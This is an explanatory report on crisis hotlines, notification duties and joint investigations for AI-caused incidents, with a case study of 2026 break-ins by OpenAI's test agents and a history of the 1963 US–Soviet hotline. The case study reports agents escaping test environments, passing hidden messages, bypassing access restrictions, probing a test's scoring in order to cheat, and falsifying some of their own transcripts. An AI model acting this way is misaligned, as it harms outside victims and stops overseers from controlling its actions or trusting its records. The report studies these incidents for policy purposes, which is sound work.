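# Hotlines, incident agreements and joint investigation bodies for AI emergencies

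## How an AI's act can be blamed on the wrong state

Governments have several ways of keeping an accident from turning into a conflict. A hotline is a direct line kept open between two governments for crises. A notification duty requires a state to tell another about a defined kind of event, such as an accident with a nuclear weapon. An incident agreement sets rules of conduct for forces that meet and gives the parties a way to review breaches. Several states or an international organisation can also set up a joint investigation body to establish the facts afterwards. Diplomats count most of these among confidence-building measures, which make a state's conduct easier to interpret without limiting its arms. The older ones were designed for ships, missiles and soldiers, but AI systems that act without orders give them a new use. In September 2026, American and Chinese negotiators proposed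 a line on which each side would report, among other things, an autonomous act that the other could mistake for an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*.

Misattribution means blaming the wrong party, in this case blaming a state for something an AI system did without that state's orders. Suppose a company in country A trains an AI model. Someone runs it on rented servers in country B as an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little supervision. The agent gets into the network of a hospital group in country C and disables it. Surgeons cancel operations, ambulances turn back, and several patients die. Within hours, C's security service can see that the traffic came from B and recognises the agent's behaviour as that of a model from A, but it cannot tell who, if anyone, intended the harm.

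Four explanations fit what C knows. A state may have ordered the attack, and that state could be A, B or another country that rented servers in B to point suspicion there. B's government may have known that a group on its soil was running such agents and left it alone. Criminals may have run the agent for ransom, using an ordinary paid account or a stolen copy of the model, in which case A's developer (the company that trains and runs the model) is also a victim. Or nobody may have ordered the attack, and the agent went through the hospital's network while carrying out a harmless assignment, perhaps a security test.

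The last possibility, that nobody ordered the act, has apparently already happened. In July 2026 agents from the AI company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that the intrusion apparently had neither a malicious human behind it nor step-by-step human direction. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. The more of them there are, the more likely C should consider it, before looking at any evidence, that nobody ordered the act.

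C's response depends on which explanation it picks, and the responses do not combine, because it is hard to mobilise against a country while asking for its deep cooperation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which about 50 people, 17 of them current or former US officials, played the senior committee of the US National Security Council. They faced a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, with no known culprit. Players said that if China had done it, it was an act of war, and the United States should move to pre-empt China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably with China in it. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with Beijing to lock down networks.

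Players found some steps that made sense whoever was guilty, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive options before they knew whom to act against. In the second turn, set a week later, the organisers told them that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, a confirmation that a real government might well never get.

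### Technical, political and legal attribution

Attribution means deciding who is responsible for an act, but people use the word for three different decisions. Technical attribution identifies the agent, model, servers and account involved. Analysts work from code, network addresses, timing and the records of companies whose services the attacker used. Identifying the system usually reveals less about who was behind the act when an AI agent is involved, because one commercial model may serve millions of customers. If C learns that the agent ran on A's model, it still knows little about who was using it.

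Political attribution is a government's decision to blame someone, whether by saying so publicly or by acting on that belief. It has no fixed standard of proof. Ministers weigh the forensic evidence along with motive, past behaviour and secret intelligence, and they may well decide before the technicians finish. Legal attribution determines which state, if any, is responsible for the act under international law.

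Answering one of these questions correctly does not answer the others. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes finer distinctions for AI-initiated cyber operations. It treats whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment as separate findings, each with its own evidence. C can be right that A's model attacked from B's servers and still be wrong about both governments' responsibility for the attack.

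### When a state answers for the act

The usual starting point in law is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles drafted by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts. The General Assembly took note of the articles in December 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of their content as binding custom. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct that the law attributes to it breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct can be attributed to a state in three main ways.

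A state is most clearly responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as its army, intelligence service and ministries. This holds even when an organ exceeds its orders. If A's cyber command had deployed the agent and the agent had then entered the hospital's systems, A would be responsible even if it could show that no officer chose the target.

A private group's conduct is harder to attribute to a state. It counts as the state's if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice required effective control over the particular operations, and held that American funding, training and equipment of the Contra rebels did not meet this test. A state can also become responsible afterwards, by acknowledging private conduct and adopting it as its own. Approval alone is not usually enough, but the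 same court found that Iran became responsible in 1979 when its leaders endorsed the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran and decided to continue it.

Under the separate duty of due diligence, a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The court stated this principle in 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. States disagree about how far it binds them in cyberspace. Where it applies, B answers for its own failure to stop the agent, which is a lesser charge than attacking a hospital. If B didn't know that the agent was running on a commercial server, it has probably not breached the duty. Once C has told B, even in a single phone call, B can no longer plead ignorance.

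These rules hold whoever deployed the AI responsible, not the AI itself, and some domestic law now does the same. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) explains that California's Assembly Bill 316 stops a defendant that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology itself, though the defendant may still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury. International lawyers have spent less time on the equivalent problem for states. Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* finds that the debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons and paid little attention to other military uses of AI.

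Evidence is the more practical obstacle. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* quotes the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, which holds that even an operation's origin in a state's government infrastructure is "usually insufficient evidence for attributing the operation to that State". In the hospital case, C's only evidence is a rented commercial server, which is weaker still.

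### Why a denial changes so little

B's government calls within the hour and denies any involvement in the attack. Invented numbers can illustrate how much this should change C's opinion. Suppose C initially thinks there is a 50% chance that B ordered the attack and a 50% chance that one of the other explanations is true. If B is guilty, there is a 95% chance it would deny the attack, since states caught in such things nearly always deny them. If B is innocent, that chance is 100%.

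By Bayes' rule, C multiplies its prior odds that B is guilty by the probability of the evidence if B is guilty, divided by its probability if B is innocent. The odds start at 1 to 1, and B's denial multiplies them by 0.95, which lowers C's estimate of B's guilt to about 49%. Even if the denial is true, it carries little weight because B would also have denied the act if it were guilty.

Now suppose that C asks for the server's logs, which record the agent's instructions, the tools it used, the account that paid for it and the connections it made. Suppose also that B would hand over logs that pass inspection with probability 0.1 if it is guilty and 0.7 if it is innocent. If the logs pass, the odds that B is guilty fall to one seventh of their previous value.

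| What C has seen (all numbers invented) | Probability if B ordered it | Probability if B did not | C's estimate that B ordered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the attack | – | – | 50% |
| B's denial | 0.95 | 1.0 | 49% |
| The denial, then logs that pass inspection | 0.1 | 0.7 | 12% |
| The denial, then a refusal or logs that fail | 0.9 | 0.3 | 74% |

The inspection's effect on C's estimate depends on the gap between 0.1 and 0.7, the assumed chances that a guilty B and an innocent B would produce convincing logs. Both numbers could easily be wrong. B controls the territory where the server stands and may be able to doctor the logs. If a guilty B could produce convincing logs half the time, they would lower C's estimate only to about 40%. The inspection's value therefore depends on records that B cannot edit, such as the hospital's own captured traffic or the account data that the developer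 holds in A. An innocent B also has reasons to refuse, because the logs may expose its intelligence methods or the secrets of a company it wants to protect. In the example, three in ten innocent governments refuse or fail to produce convincing logs, and C then thinks them more likely to be guilty than it did before it asked.

How strongly a government suspected B beforehand matters just as much. A government that is 90% sure of B's guilt when the hotline call comes will still be about 55% sure after the logs pass inspection. Between long-standing enemies, evidence that would settle the question for other states may leave the odds about even.

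The logs may show that an unknown customer with a stolen card instructed the agent, or that the agent drifted off its assignment without being told to. But they will not show whether someone in B's police had known about that customer for a year.

### What each tool does to C's estimate

In the example, each crisis tool affects a different part of the calculation. A hotline carries claims but doesn't by itself make them more credible, so a denial leaves C's estimate at 49% whether it arrives in five minutes or five days. But B can use the hotline to reach C before C retaliates, and to send something more convincing than a denial, such as an offer of logs or a promise to shut down the server that C can watch B keep. C can also use it to put B on notice. In exercises that Smith and colleagues ran, the players wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI agents before the crisis, so that both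 sides would already know the subject.

Notification duties make silence informative. Suppose that without a duty, an innocent government reports an accident early 10% of the time, while a guilty one stays silent 95% of the time. Silence then moves C from 50% to 51%. If a duty raises early reporting by innocent governments to 60%, silence moves C to 70%. (These numbers, like the others, are invented.) The parties must agree on what kind or severity of event a state has to report, since otherwise B can always say that the event did not qualify. And if a state's companies don't tell it about accidents, it will stay silent even when innocent, and under a strict duty its silence will look like guilt. A duty between states to report AI accidents therefore depends on a domestic duty for developers to report them to their government.

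Rules of conduct help earlier, by reducing the number of ambiguous events. If states agreed that nobody's agents may access hospital networks, and that developers must keep risky tests off the open internet, fewer accidents would reach other countries. The presence of an agent in a hospital network would then be a breach whatever its purpose, and C could demand an explanation without first proving hostile intent. Older rules may need rewriting before they cover machines. The American think tank CNAS (2024) notes that a Russian fighter that dumped fuel and flew in front of a US drone would have violated the two countries' Incidents at Sea agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

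In the example, a competent investigator makes it less likely that a guilty state's logs will pass inspection. If both sides trust the investigator to keep secrets, an innocent state may also be more likely to hand over its logs, which matters about as much. But investigations take time, and C's cabinet may have to decide within days. An inquiry that reports after a year can still clear B's name, but too late to prevent a strike in the first week.

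### Whether people accept that it was an accident

All of this assumes that C will calm down once it believes nobody gave the order, and the experimental evidence on that is mixed. *Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) surveyed 1,761 Americans online in February 2016 about a tense dispute with China over US military access to the East China Sea. Of those who read only the background, 40% were willing to use force to back the American claim, compared with 64% of those who read that China had deliberately shot down a US plane and killed its pilot.

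Two other groups read that a Chinese plane had made several dangerously close passes at an American one. In one version the planes narrowly missed each other, and in the other they collided and the American pilot died. Support for force was 46% after the near miss and 58% after the collision, although the two groups judged China's intentions to be much the same. The unintended death therefore added 12 points, half of what the deliberate attack added over its own baseline. A final group read that the pilot had crashed in a storm on a routine exercise, and their willingness to stand firm did not measurably rise on any of the researchers' four scales.

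An agent that escapes a badly contained test looks more like the collision than the storm, because someone on the other side took a risk and people in C died as a result. If that comparison holds, a convincing "we did not order this" would ease a crisis somewhat but leave much of the tension in place. Respondents learned what had happened from the survey itself and did not have to trust an adversary's account, so the 12 points are better read as the effect of an accident that everyone accepts as one.

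Dafoe and colleagues also reviewed historical cases and concluded that public apologies that required some sacrifice had reduced tension, for instance after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after American and Chinese planes collided near Hainan in 2001. This conclusion comes from the historical cases, not the experiment, but it suggests that a state with a runaway agent should do more than deny ordering the act. It can also apologise for the harm in the same message, though its lawyers may worry about what an apology concedes.

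*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president during a crisis near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, and neither its stated accuracy nor its crew's training made a significant difference to their recommendations. The president then used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. Every team learned that the weapon had not performed as intended, but their next choices still depended on whether China had been randomly assigned to seek escalation or to keep the status quo. In a real crisis, China's reaction would depend on whether it believed the American account of the accident.

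None of these studies asks people in a targeted country whether they would believe a hostile foreign government that said its AI had acted alone. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) comes close, with three survey experiments on how a system's autonomy changes the blame that Americans place on drone operators when a mistake kills civilians. But its respondents were judging individual operators rather than a foreign government.

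## The AI agent break-ins of 2026

Two break-ins in June and July 2026 show how long it can take to find out who is behind an AI agent's attack. On 18 June an agent that OpenAI was testing got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. From 11 to 13 July hundreds of other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody seems to have ordered either attack, and OpenAI found out about both only afterwards. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it for about a week. Australia had not noticed the Medicare break-in until OpenAI reported it.

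### Whom Hugging Face suspected

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, after detecting the intrusion earlier that week. It wrote that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish, apparently using software meant for security research, and that the company did not know which AI model was involved. It named no person, group or country, and had already reported the attack to law enforcement.

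Hugging Face did assume that someone had directed the agents to attack it. It wrote of an "attacker" who might have used either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In fact, a developer had been testing its own models with some of their safeguards switched off, which neither possibility covered. As late as 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described what "the attacker's agents" had stolen.

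The company was right that a machine had carried out the break-in. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a post-mortem on 27 July with Hugging Face's help, and Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reproduces a news report on it. The intruder had mixed very skilled work with pointless commands, repeated steps that had already worked, and left behind the keys to files it had encrypted. The logs contained thousands of lines of incoherent text. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf also noticed the intruder browsing cybersecurity datasets rather than looking for anything a thief could sell.

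All this is good evidence about the tool but does little to identify who was using it. A criminal group or an intelligence service running a swarm of agents would probably leave the same clumsy traces, and an intelligence service might well want cybersecurity datasets. Even after several days of competent forensic work with the full log of the attack, Hugging Face could not have told a government whether anyone had meant to harm the company.

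### How the two companies found the link

OpenAI had warnings long before Hugging Face did, and its technical report of 26 August lists several. On 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after a second alert, OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline, but it resumed its cyber tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others.

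The warnings OpenAI's staff saw in May and June mostly concerned trouble inside the company's own network, so a duty to report harm to outsiders would hardly have applied. But a duty to report agents that had got out of a test environment would have applied from 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the public notice, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert about its internal systems, which its responders did not yet connect with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and Hugging Face answered that it had already cancelled two of them while cleaning up after its own break-in. Willison (2026),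 in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail is that OpenAI discovered it was the culprit by making a routine security request.

Hugging Face then reported two more matches from its investigation, the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that the agents were probably its own, and OpenAI (2026) admitted it publicly on 21 July.

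None of the three matches would have been enough on its own. Many people can have the same exposed credentials. A server name in an attacker's traffic may belong to the attacker or to another victim whose machines the attacker used. The agents had used other people's property, including the storage account and an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud service. An investigator who relied on the first familiar name could have blamed any of these parties, though only one was responsible. The companies determined which one by comparing their two sets of records, which neither could have done alone.

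Hugging Face's public disclosure of the attack also helped. Until then, OpenAI apparently did not know that its agents had hit an outside company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). If Hugging Face had kept quiet, as many hacked companies do, OpenAI would still have found the credentials on 20 July but would have had less reason to connect them to a break-in.

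Hugging Face stopped suspecting malice almost as soon as OpenAI confessed. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm, though The Record noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools objects that people had decided to switch off the safeguards, and that talk of a rogue AI diverts some of the criticism from the company. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, says in the same article that the agent did the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". The two views are compatible, since people chose to run a dangerous test behind a barrier that failed but did not choose Hugging Face as a target.

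### What outsiders could check

OpenAI was reporting on its own conduct, so the value of its account depends partly on who else has checked it. The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist OpenAI's lawyers. The more independent check came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That was 44 days after the attack ended.

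Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice, the second time to give them fuller records after they had pointed out gaps. They received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. From these they estimated that some 1,200 agents had been in contact and about 700 had joined the attack. The records were too much for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

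OpenAI said in July that its models were after secret information that would help them cheat on the test, and news reports turned this into a theft of the answers. METR later concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to work out how the test's automatic scoring worked. The correction does not change who was responsible, but it shows that OpenAI's first account was slightly wrong even though the company had no obvious reason to misstate the motive.

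METR also found that agents had falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all on a small scale. This makes it harder to clear an innocent party with logs. In the hospital example, the worry was that a guilty government might doctor its logs. An innocent government could also hand over a false record in good faith, because the agent had already altered it. If C's experts found the alterations, they would reasonably suspect the government.

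OpenAI set the scope of METR's inquiry, which covered 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts that METR reviewed came from 7 July or later. The inquiry excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure and how the company had investigated itself. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI could also remove anything confidential from METR's report except the general terms of the engagement, though METR states that the report includes a note wherever OpenAI removed something important to the conclusions. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting decisions.

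The outside check covers what the agents did during one week of July, but not when people at OpenAI learned of it, which a suspicious government would care about most. The evidence on that is OpenAI's word and some support from the victim, Hugging Face, whose staff reportedly said the two companies began talking around 20 July. OpenAI disputed parts of a Reuters report on the delay but did not say which parts.

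The week after OpenAI's public admission in July, METR called for companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Companies would still decide whether to give investigators access, which is one reason others have proposed permanent investigators.

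### Australia's 84 days

The Medicare case involved a government and went much more slowly. OpenAI had assigned an agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. When the portal denied it some of the information, the agent bypassed the restrictions. It reached non-public files, including aggregate statistics and internal file names, and wrote files to an internal server. The portal held no individual medical records. Three other health and crime-statistics agencies may have had similar incidents, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

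OpenAI found the intrusion on 11 August while reviewing its models' past misbehaviour. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at a public address where researchers usually report security flaws. Five days later, Services Australia passed the message to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach while in New York for the UN General Assembly, and Australian media reported it on 24 September.

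| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get in | 11 July | 18 June |
| Victim detects the intrusion | Shortly before 16 July | Did not detect it |
| OpenAI identifies its own agents | 20 July (day 9) | 11 August (day 54) |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July (day 9) | 10 September (day 84) |
| Victim tells police or cyber authorities | By 16 July (day 5) | 15 September (day 89) |
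| Public announcement | 16 July by Hugging Face, with no culprit; 21 July by OpenAI (day 10) | 24 September (day 98) |

Australia's cyber agency heard of the breach after 89 days. The delay had three stages, each with a different cause and remedy. For the first 54 days nobody knew of the breach, so no hotline or treaty could have helped, though better monitoring at OpenAI or in Australia might have. For the next 30 days OpenAI knew and Australia did not. The company attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A legal deadline for notice would have shortened it. The last five days passed inside the Australian government after the message arrived in the wrong inbox, and an agreed contact point might have saved most of them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which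 draws on emails and texts, also describes delays in Canberra.

Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern", and was angry about the delay and the public mailbox. He also said the investigation would cover why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, said the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. A government taskforce will consider whether there was a criminal offence and whether Australian law is adequate for such cases. OpenAI replied that its models had taken actions the company did not intend and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

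Australia treated the break-in as possible wrongdoing by a private company under Australian law, not as an act of the United States. The rules on state responsibility support that choice, because OpenAI was running its own test and nothing suggests that the American government had instructed or controlled it. A claim that the United States had failed to exercise due diligence would also be weak. Australia would have to show that American officials knew about the agent in June, when OpenAI apparently did not. The next foreign victim may have a better argument, because American officials have been able to read since 21 July that OpenAI's test agents had broken into another organisation's systems.

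Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, according to METR, which has itself documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour across the major AI companies. In May, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to a Ukrainian news report, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. A government that finds an unexplained agent in its network may therefore have to question several developers, and some of them will not know the answer.

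### If the victim had been a rival

No state blamed another for either break-in, but the circumstances were about as favourable as they could be. OpenAI came forward itself. One victim was an American company it already did business with, and the other was the government of an American ally. No one died, and no essential service went down.

Suppose instead that an American developer's agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, or a Chinese developer's agents into an American one, and that the victim had noticed. The victim's government would probably ask the other government whether it was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI could honestly have told Hugging Face that it knew of no involvement in the attack. It could have told Australia the same until 11 August. A government that relied on such an answer from its developer would sincerely pass on a false denial, which would look like a lie when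 the evidence came out a few days or weeks later. It would be more careful to reply at first that it had not ordered the attack, was asking its developers to check, and would call again by a set date.

Comparing records would also be harder between rivals. Hugging Face told OpenAI which credentials it had cancelled and whose server name it had found. A victim that told a rival such things would be showing a suspected attacker how much its investigators could see and, if the suspect were guilty, which traces to remove. Each side might wait for the other to share first, and the matches that identified OpenAI within a day might never be found. A line between governments, such as the one the United States and China agreed in September, could carry this kind of evidence, but only if someone on each side had permission to share it.

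The victim might not believe a confession. Hugging Face had no reason to doubt OpenAI's, because the company gained nothing by claiming an embarrassing failure that was not its own. But a hostile government could cover up an intelligence operation by saying that one of its companies had lost control of a test, and since July 2026 that story has been plausible. If a guilty state would arrange such a confession about as often as an innocent developer would make a real one, the confession should not change the victim's mind. Records that the confessing side could not have invented, such as credentials that match a list the victim has never published, would show that the agents came from that developer, but the victim would still have to decide whether someone had sent them.

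The type of model used in an attack could also mislead people. Hugging Face thought that an unrestricted open-weight model might be behind the attack, and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Had the evidence pointed to a Chinese model, some people in Washington might have taken it as a sign of Chinese involvement, although anyone can download such a model. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai, to analyse the attack. It had first tried commercial models, which refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. GLM-5.2, running on Hugging Face's own machines, helped it work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. An American agency that suspected China might be unwilling to use a Chinese model, and without another suitable model ready, it would lose time while its government was deciding how to respond.

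A rival would also be unlikely to let the victim's experts spend six days in a leading AI laboratory with over a thousand transcripts to read. OpenAI allowed two friendly organisations to do this on terms it set, and their findings still came more than a month after its own admission. Like the players in Smith and colleagues' exercise, Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but not by whom. Unlike them, it only had to decide how to clean up its servers.

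## The 1963 Washington–Moscow hotline

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. During the crisis, a message between their leaders could take half a day. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. His letter reached the US embassy in Moscow at about 9:43 a.m. Washington time. The embassy had to translate it, encode it and telegraph it in parts. The first part arrived at the State Department at about 6 p.m. and the last at about 9 p.m., more than eleven hours after the embassy received the letter.

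Before President Kennedy could answer Khrushchev's first letter, Radio Moscow broadcast a second on the morning of 27 October, which also demanded that the Americans remove their missiles from Turkey. Kennedy sent his reply at about 8 p.m., and the White House also released it to the press so that Moscow would get it sooner. Khrushchev accepted over the radio at about 9 a.m. Washington time the next day. Radio was quick, but it made the terms public while the two leaders were still bargaining.

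### What the two governments built

Both governments had suggested better communications before the Cuban missile crisis. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, which reproduces a State Department account, traces the idea to disarmament proposals that the Americans made in April 1962 and the Soviets in July. The Soviet proposal was part of a package that Moscow would not split up. In December, after the crisis, the Americans suggested agreeing on a hotline separately from the rest of the disarmament proposals.

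American and Soviet representatives signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963. It provided for a telegraph cable from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Messages travelled by teletype, a typewriter that prints what someone types on a distant machine. Each side wrote in its own language.

The line also needed encryption that revealed neither side's secret codes. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (Federation of American Scientists, 1963), the United States sold the Soviet Union four encoding machines, and each government made the key tapes for its own messages. Each gave its tapes to the other side's embassy in its own capital, and the embassy sent them home. Operators tested the line every hour with passages from literature and other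 harmless texts.

The memorandum does not list the events that justify using the line. According to Atomic Archive, the United States had argued in its December 1962 proposal that a full list was neither necessary nor desirable, though it gave the example of a military crisis moving too fast for normal diplomacy. A leader therefore does not have to decide whether an event qualifies before using the line. But the memorandum does not require either government to report anything, so neither can infer much from the other's silence. The two governments later added duties to report certain accidents.

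Both sides preferred text to voice, mainly because of translation. A leader on the telephone has to answer at once, through an interpreter whose choice of words he cannot check. With a written message, his staff can compare the translation with the original, he can consult advisers before he replies, and both governments keep the same record. Translation takes time, but leaders need not wait for the final version. When a Soviet message reached Washington at 10:15 a.m. on 8 June 1967, President Johnson had a rough oral translation by 10:31, but the official one took until 12:35 p.m.

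The two governments agreed in 1971 to add satellite circuits. Under the terms in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America*, they kept the original circuits running until both agreed those circuits were no longer needed. The *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) added fax machines so that leaders could send maps and charts. The line has since moved to secure email, and in 2013 the two countries agreed on a separate line for cyber incidents.

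### The first crisis on the line

For almost four years the leaders used the line only to exchange New Year greetings, according to *Hot Line*, a page on the private history site The Liberty Incident. On 5 June 1967 Israel attacked Egypt, and that morning the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first substantive message. He and President Johnson had exchanged 20 messages by the time the war ended on 10 June, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

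The start was clumsy. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and Defence Secretary Robert McNamara had to have the line extended to the White House. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, sat with Johnson during the crisis and described it to Davis the following year (*Memorandum of Conversation*). The American operators had asked their Soviet counterparts how to address Kosygin, and on their advice Johnson's first message went to "Comrade Kosygin". The Soviet ambassador later told Thompson that people in Moscow had wondered whether the president was mocking them.

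Hourly tests had kept the machines working, but nobody seems to have rehearsed how a president and his staff would use them. The mistakes of 5 June support the argument in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before their new line carries anything urgent.

### The attack on USS *Liberty*

On 8 June, Israeli jets and torpedo boats attacked the American spy ship USS *Liberty* in international waters off the Sinai coast, killing 34 of its crew. The ship listened to foreign communications for the US National Security Agency, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Washington learned of the attack within about an hour, but not who had carried it out.

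The orders and telegrams of that morning, reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, call the attackers "hostile" without identifying them. Johnson wrote in his memoirs that for about seventy minutes he had no idea who was responsible, and McNamara later recalled that suspicion had fallen on Soviet forces. Before it knew who was responsible, the Sixth Fleet, the US Navy's Mediterranean force, ordered two aircraft carriers to send armed planes and authorised the pilots to destroy the attackers if they had to. The pilots were not to use more force than necessary or chase anyone towards land.

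The Israeli army called in the American naval attaché in Tel Aviv, Ernest Castle, and told him that it had attacked the ship by mistake. ADST's *Israel's Attack on the USS Liberty* (2013), from an American archive of diplomats' recollections, quotes an embassy official who recalled the Israelis saying they had mistaken it for an Egyptian vessel. Castle sent a telegram passing on Israel's "abject apologies" and its request for the positions of other American ships near the war zone.

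| Washington time, 8 June | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8:05 | Israeli jets attack; a torpedo hits the ship about half an hour later |
| 9:11 | The Pentagon's command centre hears of the attack |
| 9:39 | The Sixth Fleet authorises its pilots to use force |
| 10:14 | The attaché's telegram with Israel's admission leaves Tel Aviv |
| 10:15 | The State Department phones the Soviet embassy and says that planes are coming only to investigate |
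| 10:16 | The Joint Chiefs of Staff authorise whatever force is needed to defend the ship |
| 10:40 | The Sixth Fleet orders its carriers to recall all strikes |
| 10:45 | The admission reaches the Pentagon |
| 11:00 | The State Department tells the Soviet embassy that the attackers were Israeli |
| 11:17 | Johnson's message to Kosygin leaves on the hotline |
| 11:24 | Moscow receives it |
| 12:20 | Kosygin replies |

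Israel's admission took 31 minutes to get from Tel Aviv to the Pentagon. The Joint Chiefs authorised force against the attackers two minutes after the telegram's official time, when Israel had already apologised. At noon, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Israeli ambassador that the speed of the notification might in itself have prevented very serious consequences.

Johnson's message dealt with a different danger, that armed American planes flying from their carriers towards the Egyptian coast might look like proof that the United States was fighting on Israel's side. Egypt had been claiming since early in the war that American aircraft were doing so, and the Soviet media had joined in. On 6 June Johnson had complained, in *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, that it did not help to call the United States a participant in aggression. Now he told Kosygin that Israeli forces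 had apparently torpedoed the ship in error, that aircraft from the carrier *Saratoga* were on their way, and that "investigation is the sole purpose" of the flight. He asked Kosygin to inform the proper parties. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's President Nasser at once, which was useful because Egypt had broken off relations with Washington.

Thompson called this a very successful use of the line and said it had made a big impression on the Russians. Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow wrote the same day that the two governments had created the link partly for such moments. The archived times suggest a more modest success. The fleet had recalled its planes 44 minutes before Moscow received the message, so the flight was already ending. The Soviet embassy had received the same assurance by ordinary telephone more than an hour earlier, although it still had to relay it to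 Moscow. Soviet leaders may not have been very suspicious either. A heavily censored memorandum from Rostow to Johnson that morning appears to report that Moscow was watching American and British forces closely and knew their aircraft had stayed out of the fighting. If so, Johnson was confirming what the Soviets already knew. The claims of success also come from Americans, and the published American documents do not show how Kosygin would have interpreted the planes without the message.

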